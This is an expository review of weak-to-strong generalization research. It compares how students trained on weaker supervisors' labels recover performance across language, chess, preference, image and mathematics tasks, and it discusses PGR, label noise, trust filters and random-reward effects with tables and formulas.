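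The table also shows that overfitting can't be the main reason for the poor preference results. If naive PGR is about 10%, stopping training at the best point would raise it to only about 15%, far below the 50% or more that the largest students often reached on language tasks. Combining this ideal stopping point with the extra training on unlabelled text brought preference PGR to about 30–40%.

The type of error in the labels affects how soon students overfit. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues made several sets of faulty labels for the same language datasets, each with as many errors as a real supervisor's labels. Students overfitted much faster than with the real supervisor when the errors were on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn. With randomly placed errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

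The amount of data matters too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) simulates a small nonlinear network that learns from a simpler supervisor. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fits every label and ends up about as accurate as the supervisor. With 20,000, it predicts the true labels almost perfectly early in training. At that point it agrees with the weak labels about as often as they are correct, because it has learned the correct ones and not the wrong ones. Further training then makes it less accurate. This resembles the rise and fall on chat preferences, although a toy model can't show that the cause is the same.

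Stopping earlier is therefore reasonable advice, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from theoretical analysis that students should avoid excessive training on weak labels. Knowing when to stop is harder. On one dataset, Le and colleagues raised their Llama student's gain from 1.71 to 2.47 points by using held-out data to decide when to stop. This is weak evidence because the test had only 915 comparisons, which gives a single accuracy score a standard error of about 1.4 points. Penalizing the student for moving its internal representations away from their pretrained state produced a larger gain of 3.57 points.

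They also tried the confidence loss, which beat naive fine-tuning in six of their twelve combinations of dataset and model pair and did worse in the other six. Their students had at most about eight times as many parameters as their supervisors, and Burns and colleagues also found that this loss helped little when the gap was small.

### Why the tasks might differ

Burns and colleagues list the difference in results between language tasks and chat preferences as an open question. They tested some possible causes, mostly within a single task, so their experiments show what can change recovery but not why it differed across these three tasks.

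Salience has the best support in the case of preferences. The extra training on unlabelled text was meant to increase it, and recovery went up. Wen and colleagues give more indirect evidence. One method found by their AI agents, which combines the weak labels with the student's own prompted judgments, reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat test. On the company's production preference data, with a much larger Claude model, the same method gained only 0.5 points of accuracy, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the base model's own preferences were too weak on these data to correct many labels. They suspect that better prompting would have brought out stronger preferences, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

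Low salience is a less convincing explanation for chess. The larger models could already solve puzzles by continuing the game, and some got worse after training on weak labels. They evidently had relevant skill, and fine-tuning overrode part of it.

That points to imitation. In the appendix experiments, the type of mistake can change recovery greatly even when the number of mistakes stays the same, so the type of mistake could in principle explain a contrast this large. But those experiments used language datasets, and nobody has measured whether a small model's chess or preference mistakes are easier to copy than its mistakes on language tasks.

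As on language tasks, larger students agreed less with their supervisors on chess and preferences. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, in a regression setting (predicting numbers), the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's misfit to the weak labels, so more disagreement guarantees a larger gain. On chess, however, the larger students recovered less of the performance gap even though they disagreed more.

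The form of the output may explain part of this. On a yes-or-no question, a student that rejects a wrong answer is automatically right. On chess it can replace one bad move with another. In the formula for the gain on yes-or-no tasks, the share of mistakes that the student does not repeat (1 − m) therefore gives way to c, the share of wrong moves that it replaces with the correct one:

gain = (1 − a)c − a(1 − r)

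Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, and the student repeats 90% of its correct moves and 60% of its wrong ones. If the student found the right move every time it rejected a wrong one, c would be 0.4 and the gain 25 points. If it found the right move only a quarter of those times, c would be 0.1 and the gain 4 points, even though the agreement rates would be the same.

It remains conjecture that generating an answer instead of classifying it has this effect, because Burns and colleagues did not vary the output while holding the task fixed, for example by asking the same models whether a proposed move is the best one. The output form also can't explain all of the results. Preferences are a two-way choice, yet they did worse than chess at small gaps. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues had open models generate chess moves in 2026, their largest Qwen3 student came within two points of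 its ceiling after naive fine-tuning on labels from a supervisor that could solve few puzzles itself.

Another possible cause is that weak supervisors get the hard examples wrong, and correct labels on easy examples may not be enough. Lichess gives each puzzle an Elo rating based on how people fare against it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. However, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on language tasks.

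A chess student may therefore gain little on hard puzzles even if filtering removes every mistake from its supervisor's labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem in mathematics in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Simply filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. However, the chess experiment used human ratings of difficulty, and a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

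## One student under supervisors of different strength

In the GPT-4 family, recovery on language tasks and chess was lower with weaker supervisors. But those supervisors were separate pretrained models, so the weaker ones also had fewer parameters and less pretraining. An experimenter can isolate the effect of supervisor accuracy by keeping the student and most of the supervisor fixed and varying only how well the supervisor learned the task.

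### Image labels: recovery falls with the supervisor's accuracy

Two months after the OpenAI paper, *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) tested one student under supervisors of different strength, using the same kind of image models. AlexNet was the supervisor and a DINO vision transformer was the student. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into numerical features, and a final layer, which turns the features into a category. Liu and Alahi left AlexNet's encoder unchanged and trained the final layer for different numbers of steps, producing supervisors that ranged from poor to competent. The student's ceiling was 74% throughout.

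PGR was substantial when the supervisor was closest to the ceiling, and it fell with each weaker supervisor. Noise at small gaps probably doesn't explain this. A fully trained AlexNet scored 56.6% in the OpenAI experiment, so even the smallest gap here was presumably about 17 points.

The student may still have outperformed the weaker supervisors by more points. For example, if PGR were 0.5 under a supervisor with 55% accuracy and 0.35 under one with 40%, the student would outperform the first by 9.5 points and the second by 11.9. But it would end up much less accurate under the weaker supervisor, at 51.9% instead of 64.5%.

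Supervisor accuracy may matter so much here partly because DINO learned from images without labels. It can distinguish many kinds of images, but it can learn which category name belongs to each kind only from the weak labels.

As a remedy, Liu and Alahi replaced the single supervisor with several specialists, each covering some of the categories. They first trained the student on a generalist's labels, then used the student's predictions to decide which specialist should label each picture. They also discarded labels that were implausible given the student's predictions. With a perfect choice of specialist for each picture, each doubling of the number of specialists, up to eight, raised label accuracy by more than 5 points. Choosing specialists with the student's predictions achieved about two thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists, the full method beat the single-supervisor baseline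 by more than 15% in PGR.

### Chat answers: closer pairs gain more, and so do stronger students

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first released in October 2025, examines the capability gap in chat training. The student learns from answers that the supervisor writes. Its score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's. The paper reports gains as improvements in win rate over the untrained student, not as PGR.

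The method needs two copies of the supervisor, one from before preference training (p_before) and one from after it (p_after). It writes each answer token by token, favoring tokens with a high value of

log p_after − (1 − α) · log p_before

With α = 1, the trained copy generates text as usual. Lower values favor tokens that preference training made more likely, so the answers should reflect less of the small model's general weakness. The student is trained first to imitate these answers, then to prefer them to its own.

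A student with 7 billion parameters gained significantly more from a supervisor of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion. A 7B student with a 3B supervisor also gained significantly more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor. The paper concludes that smaller gaps help and that stronger students gain more.

These conclusions can both hold, although they seem contradictory. A better supervisor narrows the gap by improving the labels, while a stronger student learns more from the same labels even though it widens the gap, as seen in the GPT-4 family on language tasks.

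The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Going from 1.5B→3B to 3B→7B improves both the supervisor and the student, so the extra gain could come from either. Comparing 1.5B→3B with 1.5B→7B would isolate the student's effect. The 7B→7B pair isn't really weak-to-strong training, since the supervisor is the student's own model after preference training.

The paper's main results also contain a cleaner comparison, in which a Qwen2.5-7B student imitates ordinary answers from the same 3-billion-parameter supervisor before and after its preference training. The scores are averages over two benchmarks with two win rates each:

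| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student before training | Student after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before preference training | 22.8 | 35.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after preference training | 37.8 | 35.2 | 35.9 |

In both cases the student scored within 2 points of its supervisor, so under plain imitation its performance depended almost entirely on the supervisor's quality. The student scored almost 12 points lower with the weaker supervisor than with the stronger one.

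With the contrastive method, the supervisor's score mattered much less. After preference training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor scored around 7 points higher than the Llama supervisor of the same size, but each student's score differed by only about a point between supervisors, which is within the noise of these benchmarks. The Qwen2.5-7B student reached 52.7 under the Qwen supervisor and 51.7 under the Llama one, and a Llama3-8B student reached 42.8 and 41.6. How much the supervisor's strength matters therefore seems to depend on how the student learns from it.

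### Mathematics: recovery barely changes

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one student, Qwen3-8B, under three supervisors from its own family and tested it on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The untrained student solved 18.9% of them. With naive training, which here means no filtering of the weak labels, the results were:

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student, weak labels | Student, correct labels | Recovery over the untrained student | PGR |
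|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 27.4% | 83.5% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 84.7% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 83.2% | 0.83 |

The supervisor's score more than quadrupled, while recovery relative to the untrained student stayed between 83% and 85%. One percentage point of recovery is about 0.1 points of accuracy here, so these differences in recovery are too small to be meaningful.

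PGR, calculated from the same scores, is highest under the weakest supervisor, the reverse of the image result. This is mostly because the student starts so far ahead of that supervisor. With no training, the student would already have a PGR of 0.63 against the 1.7B supervisor, compared with zero against the 8B supervisor, which is the same model as the student.

The flat recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the supervisors' labels differed less in accuracy than their AIME scores did. The students trained on Omni-MATH, a separate collection that includes many easier problems. For the naive baseline, Uzunoğlu and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, measured how often the model was right in each group, and used that accuracy to set each group's share. If they took more from the groups with higher accuracy, the labels were cleaner than they would have been in a purely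 random draw. Measuring accuracy also requires correct answers, which a real weak supervisor wouldn't have.

The amount of training data also varied, with 416 problems under the smallest supervisor, 543 under the middle one and 561 under the largest. In each case, the student trained on correct labels had the same number of problems, so the recovery percentage does not fully reflect the effect of having fewer usable labels.

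Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a trust filter, a small network that reads the supervisor's internal activations and predicts which of its answers are right. The answers it kept were 68.5%, 67.6% and 72.6% correct, in order of supervisor size. Recovery was again flat, at 91.0%, 91.7% and 89.2%, which is unsurprising because the labels were about equally good.

The training method probably makes wrong labels less harmful as well. The students learned by reinforcement learning, using a method called GRPO. The student writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

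advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

A wrong label misleads the student only if some of the student's solutions reach the same wrong answer. If none do, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the student learns nothing from that problem.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a model trained using its own majority answers as labels. Only 37% of these labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and rightly earned nothing.

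### Would the student have improved under any labels?

A more serious objection is that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues (2025) showed this with an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, recovery would be high and flat across supervisors simply because the labels hardly matter.

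Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible cause is clipping, the part of the training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Clipping may strengthen behaviors the model already has, such as reasoning in code, regardless of the reward. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy (how varied its answers are) and doesn't exploit any information in the rewards.

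Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these problems, a Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards gave at most small and unstable improvements.

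In an appendix, Uzunoğlu and colleagues answer the objection by switching to a student less prone to the effect. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 problems labelled by Gemma3-1B and tested it on MATH-500. The supervisor scored 43.5%.

| Training | Student's score | Recovery over the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0% |
| Weak labels, naive | 43.0% | −47% |
| Weak labels, trust filter | 51.1% | 92% |
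| Correct labels | 51.7% | 100% |

This is good evidence that the trust filter works for reasons other than random-reward gains, but those gains could still explain the flat line under naive training. Naive training lowered the Llama student's score by 2.8 points, although on a 500-problem test some of that drop could be chance. The Qwen3 students may therefore have recovered 83% to 85% partly because they were Qwen models. Training Qwen3-8B on the same problems with random rewards would test this directly. Without that control, the mathematics results are weak evidence that supervisor strength doesn't matter.

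### Supervisors close to chance

A supervisor that solves 4% of AIME problems is far above chance, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a random guess is right about one time in a thousand. A supervisor with 55% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task is much closer to chance.

Even that supervisor can teach a student a lot if its mistakes are random. Suppose a student treats 1,000 questions as alike, and the correct answer to all of them is yes. A supervisor with 55% accuracy labels about 550 of them yes, give or take 16, so the majority label is almost certainly right. With 51% accuracy, the majority label is right about 75% of the time for 1,000 questions and about 98% of the time for 10,000. More labels can therefore make up for lower accuracy, as long as the supervisor is better than chance.

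Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified classification problem in which the supervisor's labels approach random guesses as the problem grows. They prove that, depending on the setting, the student either still learns to classify successfully or ends up guessing too. Their analysis also supports using soft labels where they are available.

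For reinforcement learning, a simple formula gives the strength of the remaining signal. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that earn a reward by mistake, and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that are denied one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If errors are random, theory predicts that the model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, doesn't learn when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. Lv and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi summarize, tested this by reversing the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, J is only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed, J is zero and the model didn't learn.

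The failure at 50% also shows that Qwen models do not always improve under random rewards. Not every model tolerates having 40% of the rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Why systematic mistakes do more damage

In the artificial tests by Burns and colleagues, students averaged out random mistakes but kept systematic ones. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compares the two kinds of mistakes on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With half of the labels wrong at random, a classifier reached 85.4% accuracy. When every wrong label was the next category in the list after the correct one, accuracy fell to 40.7%.

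Label counts explain most of the difference. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong categories, each of those gets about 5.6% of the labels, so the correct category, with 50%, is still by far the most common. If the errors all go to one category, it ties with the correct one, and the labels no longer show which is right.

Real supervisors' mistakes fall somewhere between these extremes. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trains medical-image classifiers on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images with text, and on correct labels corrupted at random to the same error rate. On tissue samples and skin lesions, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.08 to 0.20 lower in area under the ROC curve than students trained on the randomly corrupted labels. On chest X-rays, they scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher. One guess is that a mistake that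 confuses two related diseases still gives the student some information, which a random label does not.

Results on language data match those on the first two image sets. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark on finding names in text, where real errors by experts, crowd workers and language models harmed students considerably more than simulated errors did. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, AI judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. That threshold is far above the near-chance accuracy of the rewards that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated when the errors were random.

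A supervisor's wrong labels are a particular danger in reinforcement learning when the student would make the same mistakes, because its wrong answers then match the labels and earn rewards. Zhu and colleagues, also in the survey, made wrong labels from the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A supervisor from the student's own model family may be more likely to share its mistakes.

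Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the general condition for correcting a supervisor: the student must be unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a student that predicts numbers and can represent only certain patterns. The supervisor's squared error splits into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first and filters out the second, so

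student's error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A more accurate supervisor is no better for this student if it only reduces error that the student would have filtered out.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data, in any amount, cannot generally determine which supervisor is best for a given student. They construct two situations that have the same supervisor predictions and the same trained students but different correct answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels.

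## Qwen3 and OLMo 2: students of growing size under one small supervisor

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested what happens when students grow but their supervisor stays the same, which experiments that vary the supervisor can't show. They gave open models of increasing size labels from one small supervisor. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, students of every size gained most of what they would have gained from correct labels. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family, larger students gained a much smaller share than smaller ones, although a single dataset accounts for much of the decline.

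### General-knowledge questions

The students answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Four datasets (OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and SciQ) are about science, and SocialIQA is about everyday social situations. OLMo2-1B labelled the training questions for OLMo2 students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B labelled them for five Qwen3 students with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The supervisors and students were all base models.

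For each dataset, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the number of training examples to the number of training labels the supervisor got right, up to a limit of 2,000. For naive fine-tuning, they picked the examples at random, so the labels were wrong about as often as the supervisor usually is. For the ceiling, they used the same number of correct labels. The results below are averages over the five datasets. The supervisors scored 43.1% (OLMo2-1B) and 52.6% (Qwen3-0.6B).

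| Student | Untrained | Weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery over the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 91% | 0.91 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% | 0.85 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 71% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76% | 0.93 |
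| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% | 0.97 |

Recovery in the Qwen3 family shows no clear trend. Correct labels add only 6 to 9 points to these students, so one point of accuracy shifts recovery by 11 to 18 percentage points, and most of the variation between 71% and 87% could be noise. The fall in the OLMo2 family is too large to be mostly noise. The size ratio between student and supervisor doesn't explain the contrast, because Qwen3-14B has about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor and OLMo2-13B only 13 times as many.

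The smallest student in each family is the same model as its supervisor. These two models improved by about 6 points after training on their own answers, so some of the gain evidently doesn't require new information from the supervisor.

The OLMo 2 average also covers widely different results across datasets. On OpenBookQA, weak labels cut the 13B student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while correct labels raised it to 80.0%. With weak labels, the same student improved on each of the other four datasets. Without OpenBookQA, recovery is 93% for the 1B student, 68% for the 7B student and 70% for the 13B student, so it still drops after the smallest model but no longer falls sharply at the largest.

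Low supervisor accuracy can't fully explain the damage on OpenBookQA. OLMo2-1B scores 33.4% on both OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, where guessing would give about 25%. But on ARC-Challenge its labels raised the 13B student's accuracy by 2.4 points, nearly as much as the 2.8 points from correct labels. Training on either kind of label changed the student less on ARC-Challenge than on OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA has more than four times as many training questions, which may have given the student more chance to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

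Qwen3-0.6B is only a little better on OpenBookQA, at 38.6%, yet all of its students improved. The two families differ in both pretraining and supervisor accuracy, so these results can't show which difference matters.

### A PGR of 0.83 for a gain of less than one point

By PGR, the OLMo2-13B student looks like a success:

PGR = (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 31.6 / 38.1 = 0.83

recovery over the untrained student = (74.7 − 73.8) / (81.2 − 73.8) = 0.9 / 7.4 = 0.12

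Weak labels raised the student's accuracy by 0.9 points, and the same number of correct labels would have raised it by 7.4. PGR is high because the student was already 30.7 points ahead of its supervisor before training. Without this training, its PGR would have been 30.7/38.1, or 0.81.

The 7B student's results are similar, with a PGR of 26.2/30.7 = 0.85 and a recovery of 4.2/8.7 = 0.48. Its PGR was already 0.72 before training.

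A simple formula connects the two measures. If u is the untrained student's PGR and R is recovery over the untrained student, then

PGR = u + (1 − u) × R

For the 13B student, PGR is 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.12, so training contributed only about 0.02. In the OLMo2 family, u, the part of PGR the student had before training, rises from 0 to 0.72 to 0.81 as the student grows, so PGR barely changes even though recovery falls from 91% to 12%. A high PGR can therefore mostly reflect what the student knew before training.

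These values aren't directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who first fine-tuned their supervisors on correct labels. The supervisors here were scored untuned, which makes the student's lead before training larger. Tuning would not have removed that lead, since OLMo2-1B reaches only 49.6% when trained on correct labels, and against a supervisor at that level the untrained 13B student would still have a PGR of 0.77.

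PGR can also be lower than recovery when a tuned supervisor beats the untrained student. In *EnsemW2S*, a study of combining weak supervisors, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on labels from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. On Quartz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, the supervisor scored 81.3%, the untrained student 60.0%, the trained student 85.0% and the ceiling model 88.8%. That gives a PGR of 0.49 but a recovery of 87%.

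Most of that recovery probably came from correct labels rather than weak ones. The student also trained on the correctly labelled half of the data, which Agrawal and colleagues had used to train the supervisor. A student trained on what appears to be this half alone scored 83.5%, so the weak labels added perhaps 1.5 points.

### Chess puzzles

On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues described each position as a list of pieces and squares and asked for the best move. The base models often failed to write a valid move and scored 0%. The researchers therefore lightly trained the supervisors on 10,000 solved puzzles, after which OLMo2-1B solved 28.5% of the test puzzles and Qwen3-0.6B solved 6.9%. The students then trained on 50,000 other puzzles.

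| Student | Weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery over the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 34.7% | 37.7% | 92% | 0.67 |
| OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 52.9% | 70% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 54.5% | 70% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 14.9% | 71% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 23.0% | 96% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 36.3% | 74% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 37.0% | 91% | 0.89 |
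| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% | 0.95 |

The larger OLMo 2 students recover less than the smallest one by either measure, which resembles the chess result in the GPT-4 family. The Qwen3 students again differ from OLMo 2, and the largest does about as well as any of them. It learned from labels that were presumably about 93% wrong, so it probably already had much of the skill and mainly learned the answer format.

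On chess, the ceiling may also be below the model's best possible score, because it is measured after one pass through 50,000 correct labels. Qwen3-14B scores 39.9% this way, but 44.1% when trained on a better-chosen set of weakly labelled puzzles, and higher still at the end of a chain. A recovery of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the student came close to its limit.

The ceiling is noisy too. Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 correct labels and 36.3% after 50,000, so a difference of two or three points between neighboring students is only weak evidence of a real difference.

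### The trust filter

If wrong labels are what holds the larger students back, removing them should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with the trust filter that they also used in mathematics. It works as follows:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a related dataset that already has correct answers, and the researchers mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. For each answer, they record the supervisor's internal state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer at the final token of the answer.
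3. They train a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether the answer was right. Its output is a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The supervisor labels the new questions, for which the researchers have no correct answers, and the network scores each label.
5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. To keep the comparison fair, their number is the same as in naive fine-tuning.

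Recovery over the untrained student changed as follows:

| Student | Knowledge, naive | Knowledge, filter | Chess, naive | Chess, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 91% | 114% | 92% | 99% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48% | 99% | 70% | 78% |
| OLMo2-13B | 12% | 96% | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71% | 97% | 71% | 104% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 104% | 96% | 110% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 93% | 74% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 96% | 91% | 103% |
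| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 101% | 95% | 110% |

With the filter, recovery on the knowledge questions hardly depends on student size. This suggests that the larger OLMo 2 students recovered little because of the wrong labels, not because they had nothing to learn from a small supervisor.

The knowledge results deserve somewhat less weight because the filter may have trained on some of the questions it later judged. It learned from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues put the number of labelled examples at about 100,000. MMLU has far fewer exam questions of its own, but it comes with a training set of about that size, which gathers questions from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. The overlap could have occurred if they used that set.

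The filter's accuracy fits this suspicion. On OLMo2-1B's answers, the filter's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was between 0.996 and 1.000 for OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets, but only 0.78 for SciQ and 0.69 for SocialIQA. Without an overlap, the OpenBookQA result would mean that a model with 33% accuracy on that dataset almost perfectly encodes whether its answers are right.

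SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the better test. On these two together, naive recovery was 102%, 80% and 74% for the 1B, 7B and 13B students, and the filter raised it to 121%, 94% and 97%. The filter still seems to help larger students, but naive recovery declined much less with student size here, so the filter had less of a decline to remove.

On chess, the filter made little difference to the larger OLMo2 students, although 93% of the labels it kept were correct. The 13B student rose from 38.3% to 41.5%, still 13 points below its score with correct labels. The 7% of labels that were wrong probably don't explain the whole gap. The rest might come from the filter's tendency to keep easy puzzles, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues found when they applied it to Qwen3-0.6B's labels. This tendency makes sense, since a weak supervisor is right mostly on easy puzzles.

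To test the effect of easier puzzles alone, they also trained Qwen3 students on randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set but about as many wrong labels as before filtering. Compared with naive fine-tuning, the 1.7B and 4B students each improved by 2.7 points, while the 8B student lost 1.0 and the 14B student lost 2.2. Easy examples thus seem to help small students more than large ones.

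That can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3-14B did very well with the filter. Even with correct labels, it scored 43.6% after training on the filtered puzzles, against 39.9% after training on random ones. The filter's choice of puzzles therefore helped this student in some way besides making the labels more accurate.

The filter's main drawback is that it needs correct labels from a closely related task, though not for the questions the student trains on. A filter trained on chess and applied to knowledge questions had an area under the curve of 0.56, barely better than guessing. For chess, the labelled puzzles came from the same collection as the new ones, and the area rose from 0.84 with 1,000 labelled puzzles to 0.96 with 50,000. The filter also needs access to the supervisor's internal state, which researchers have for a small model but not for a person.

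A simpler filter keeps the answers that the supervisor assigns the highest probability when given five solved examples. This raised recovery on the knowledge questions to 106%, 79% and 55% for the three OLMo2 students. The filter needs far fewer correct labels, but much of the decline remains.

### Grids of supervisor and student sizes

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used only one supervisor per family on these tasks, so they can't show whether the effect of student size depends on the supervisor. Agrawal and colleagues varied both the supervisor and the student across 15 pairs of Pythia models, which are small open models from EleutherAI, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the students only on weak labels and averaged each result over three runs.

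On Quartz, where each question has two options, the 70M and 160M supervisors were at chance, and students of every size stayed there too. The other six pairs are more informative:

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor's test score | Accuracy of its labels | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M → 1B | 59.3% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 63.4% | −0.75 |
| 410M → 1.4B | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 68.8% | −0.36 |
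| 410M → 2.8B | 58.3% | 55.9% | 55.7% | 73.4% | −0.17 |
| 1B → 1.4B | 62.0% | 58.6% | 58.9% | 68.6% | −0.46 |
| 1B → 2.8B | 62.1% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 73.3% | −0.05 |
| 1.4B → 2.8B | 69.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.8% | −0.41 |

All six students did worse than their supervisors. Under the 410M supervisor, the three students fell short by a nearly constant amount: 3.1, 3.3 and 2.6 points. PGR seems to improve steadily as the student grows because the gap in its denominator widens, which moves PGR towards zero.

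The supervisors were less accurate on the questions they labelled than on the test. Five of the six students came within about a point of their labels' accuracy, which suggests that they mostly reproduced what they had learned. Only the 2.8B student under the 1B supervisor was clearly more accurate than its labels.

Larger students did gain more in a harder version of the experiment, where the supervisors trained on easy questions and the students learned from the supervisors' labels on hard ones. The 1B student scored 0.3 points below its 410M supervisor, while the 1.4B student scored about 2.5 points above it and the 2.8B student about 3.5 above. The 1.4B and 2.8B students both had a PGR of 0.18, so the 2.8B student gained about a point more without recovering a larger share of the gap.

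On ARC, too, a positive PGR is weak evidence that the students learned from the supervisor's labels. The 70M supervisor labelled only 24% to 26% of the training questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Its students with 410 million parameters or more still scored 27% to 31%, with PGRs between 0.52 and 0.66. They can't have learned the answers from those labels, so they presumably knew them already.

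In other studies with open models, better supervisors generally produce better students, but the studies differ on how much of the gap the students recover. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, student accuracy rose with the supervisor's capability across pairs of Pythia models. Students trained with modified losses beat their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings, so the failures on Quartz are not a general property of Pythia models.

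Lang and colleagues kept Qwen-14B as the student and varied only the supervisor. With naive fine-tuning, PGR on science questions was 46% under GPT-2 and 45% under the much stronger Qwen-1.8B, and on commonsense reading questions it was 21% under both. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it was 4% under GPT-2 and 18% under Qwen-1.8B. So even with the same models, the effect of a weaker supervisor depends on the task.

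*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* also covers a full grid of teacher and student sizes, for distillation during pretraining. Smaller teachers still improved larger students on unfamiliar text and on downstream tasks. On text like their training data, larger students benefited less, and every smaller teacher made the 8-billion-parameter student worse. Whether a wide gap hurts can therefore depend on the test used.

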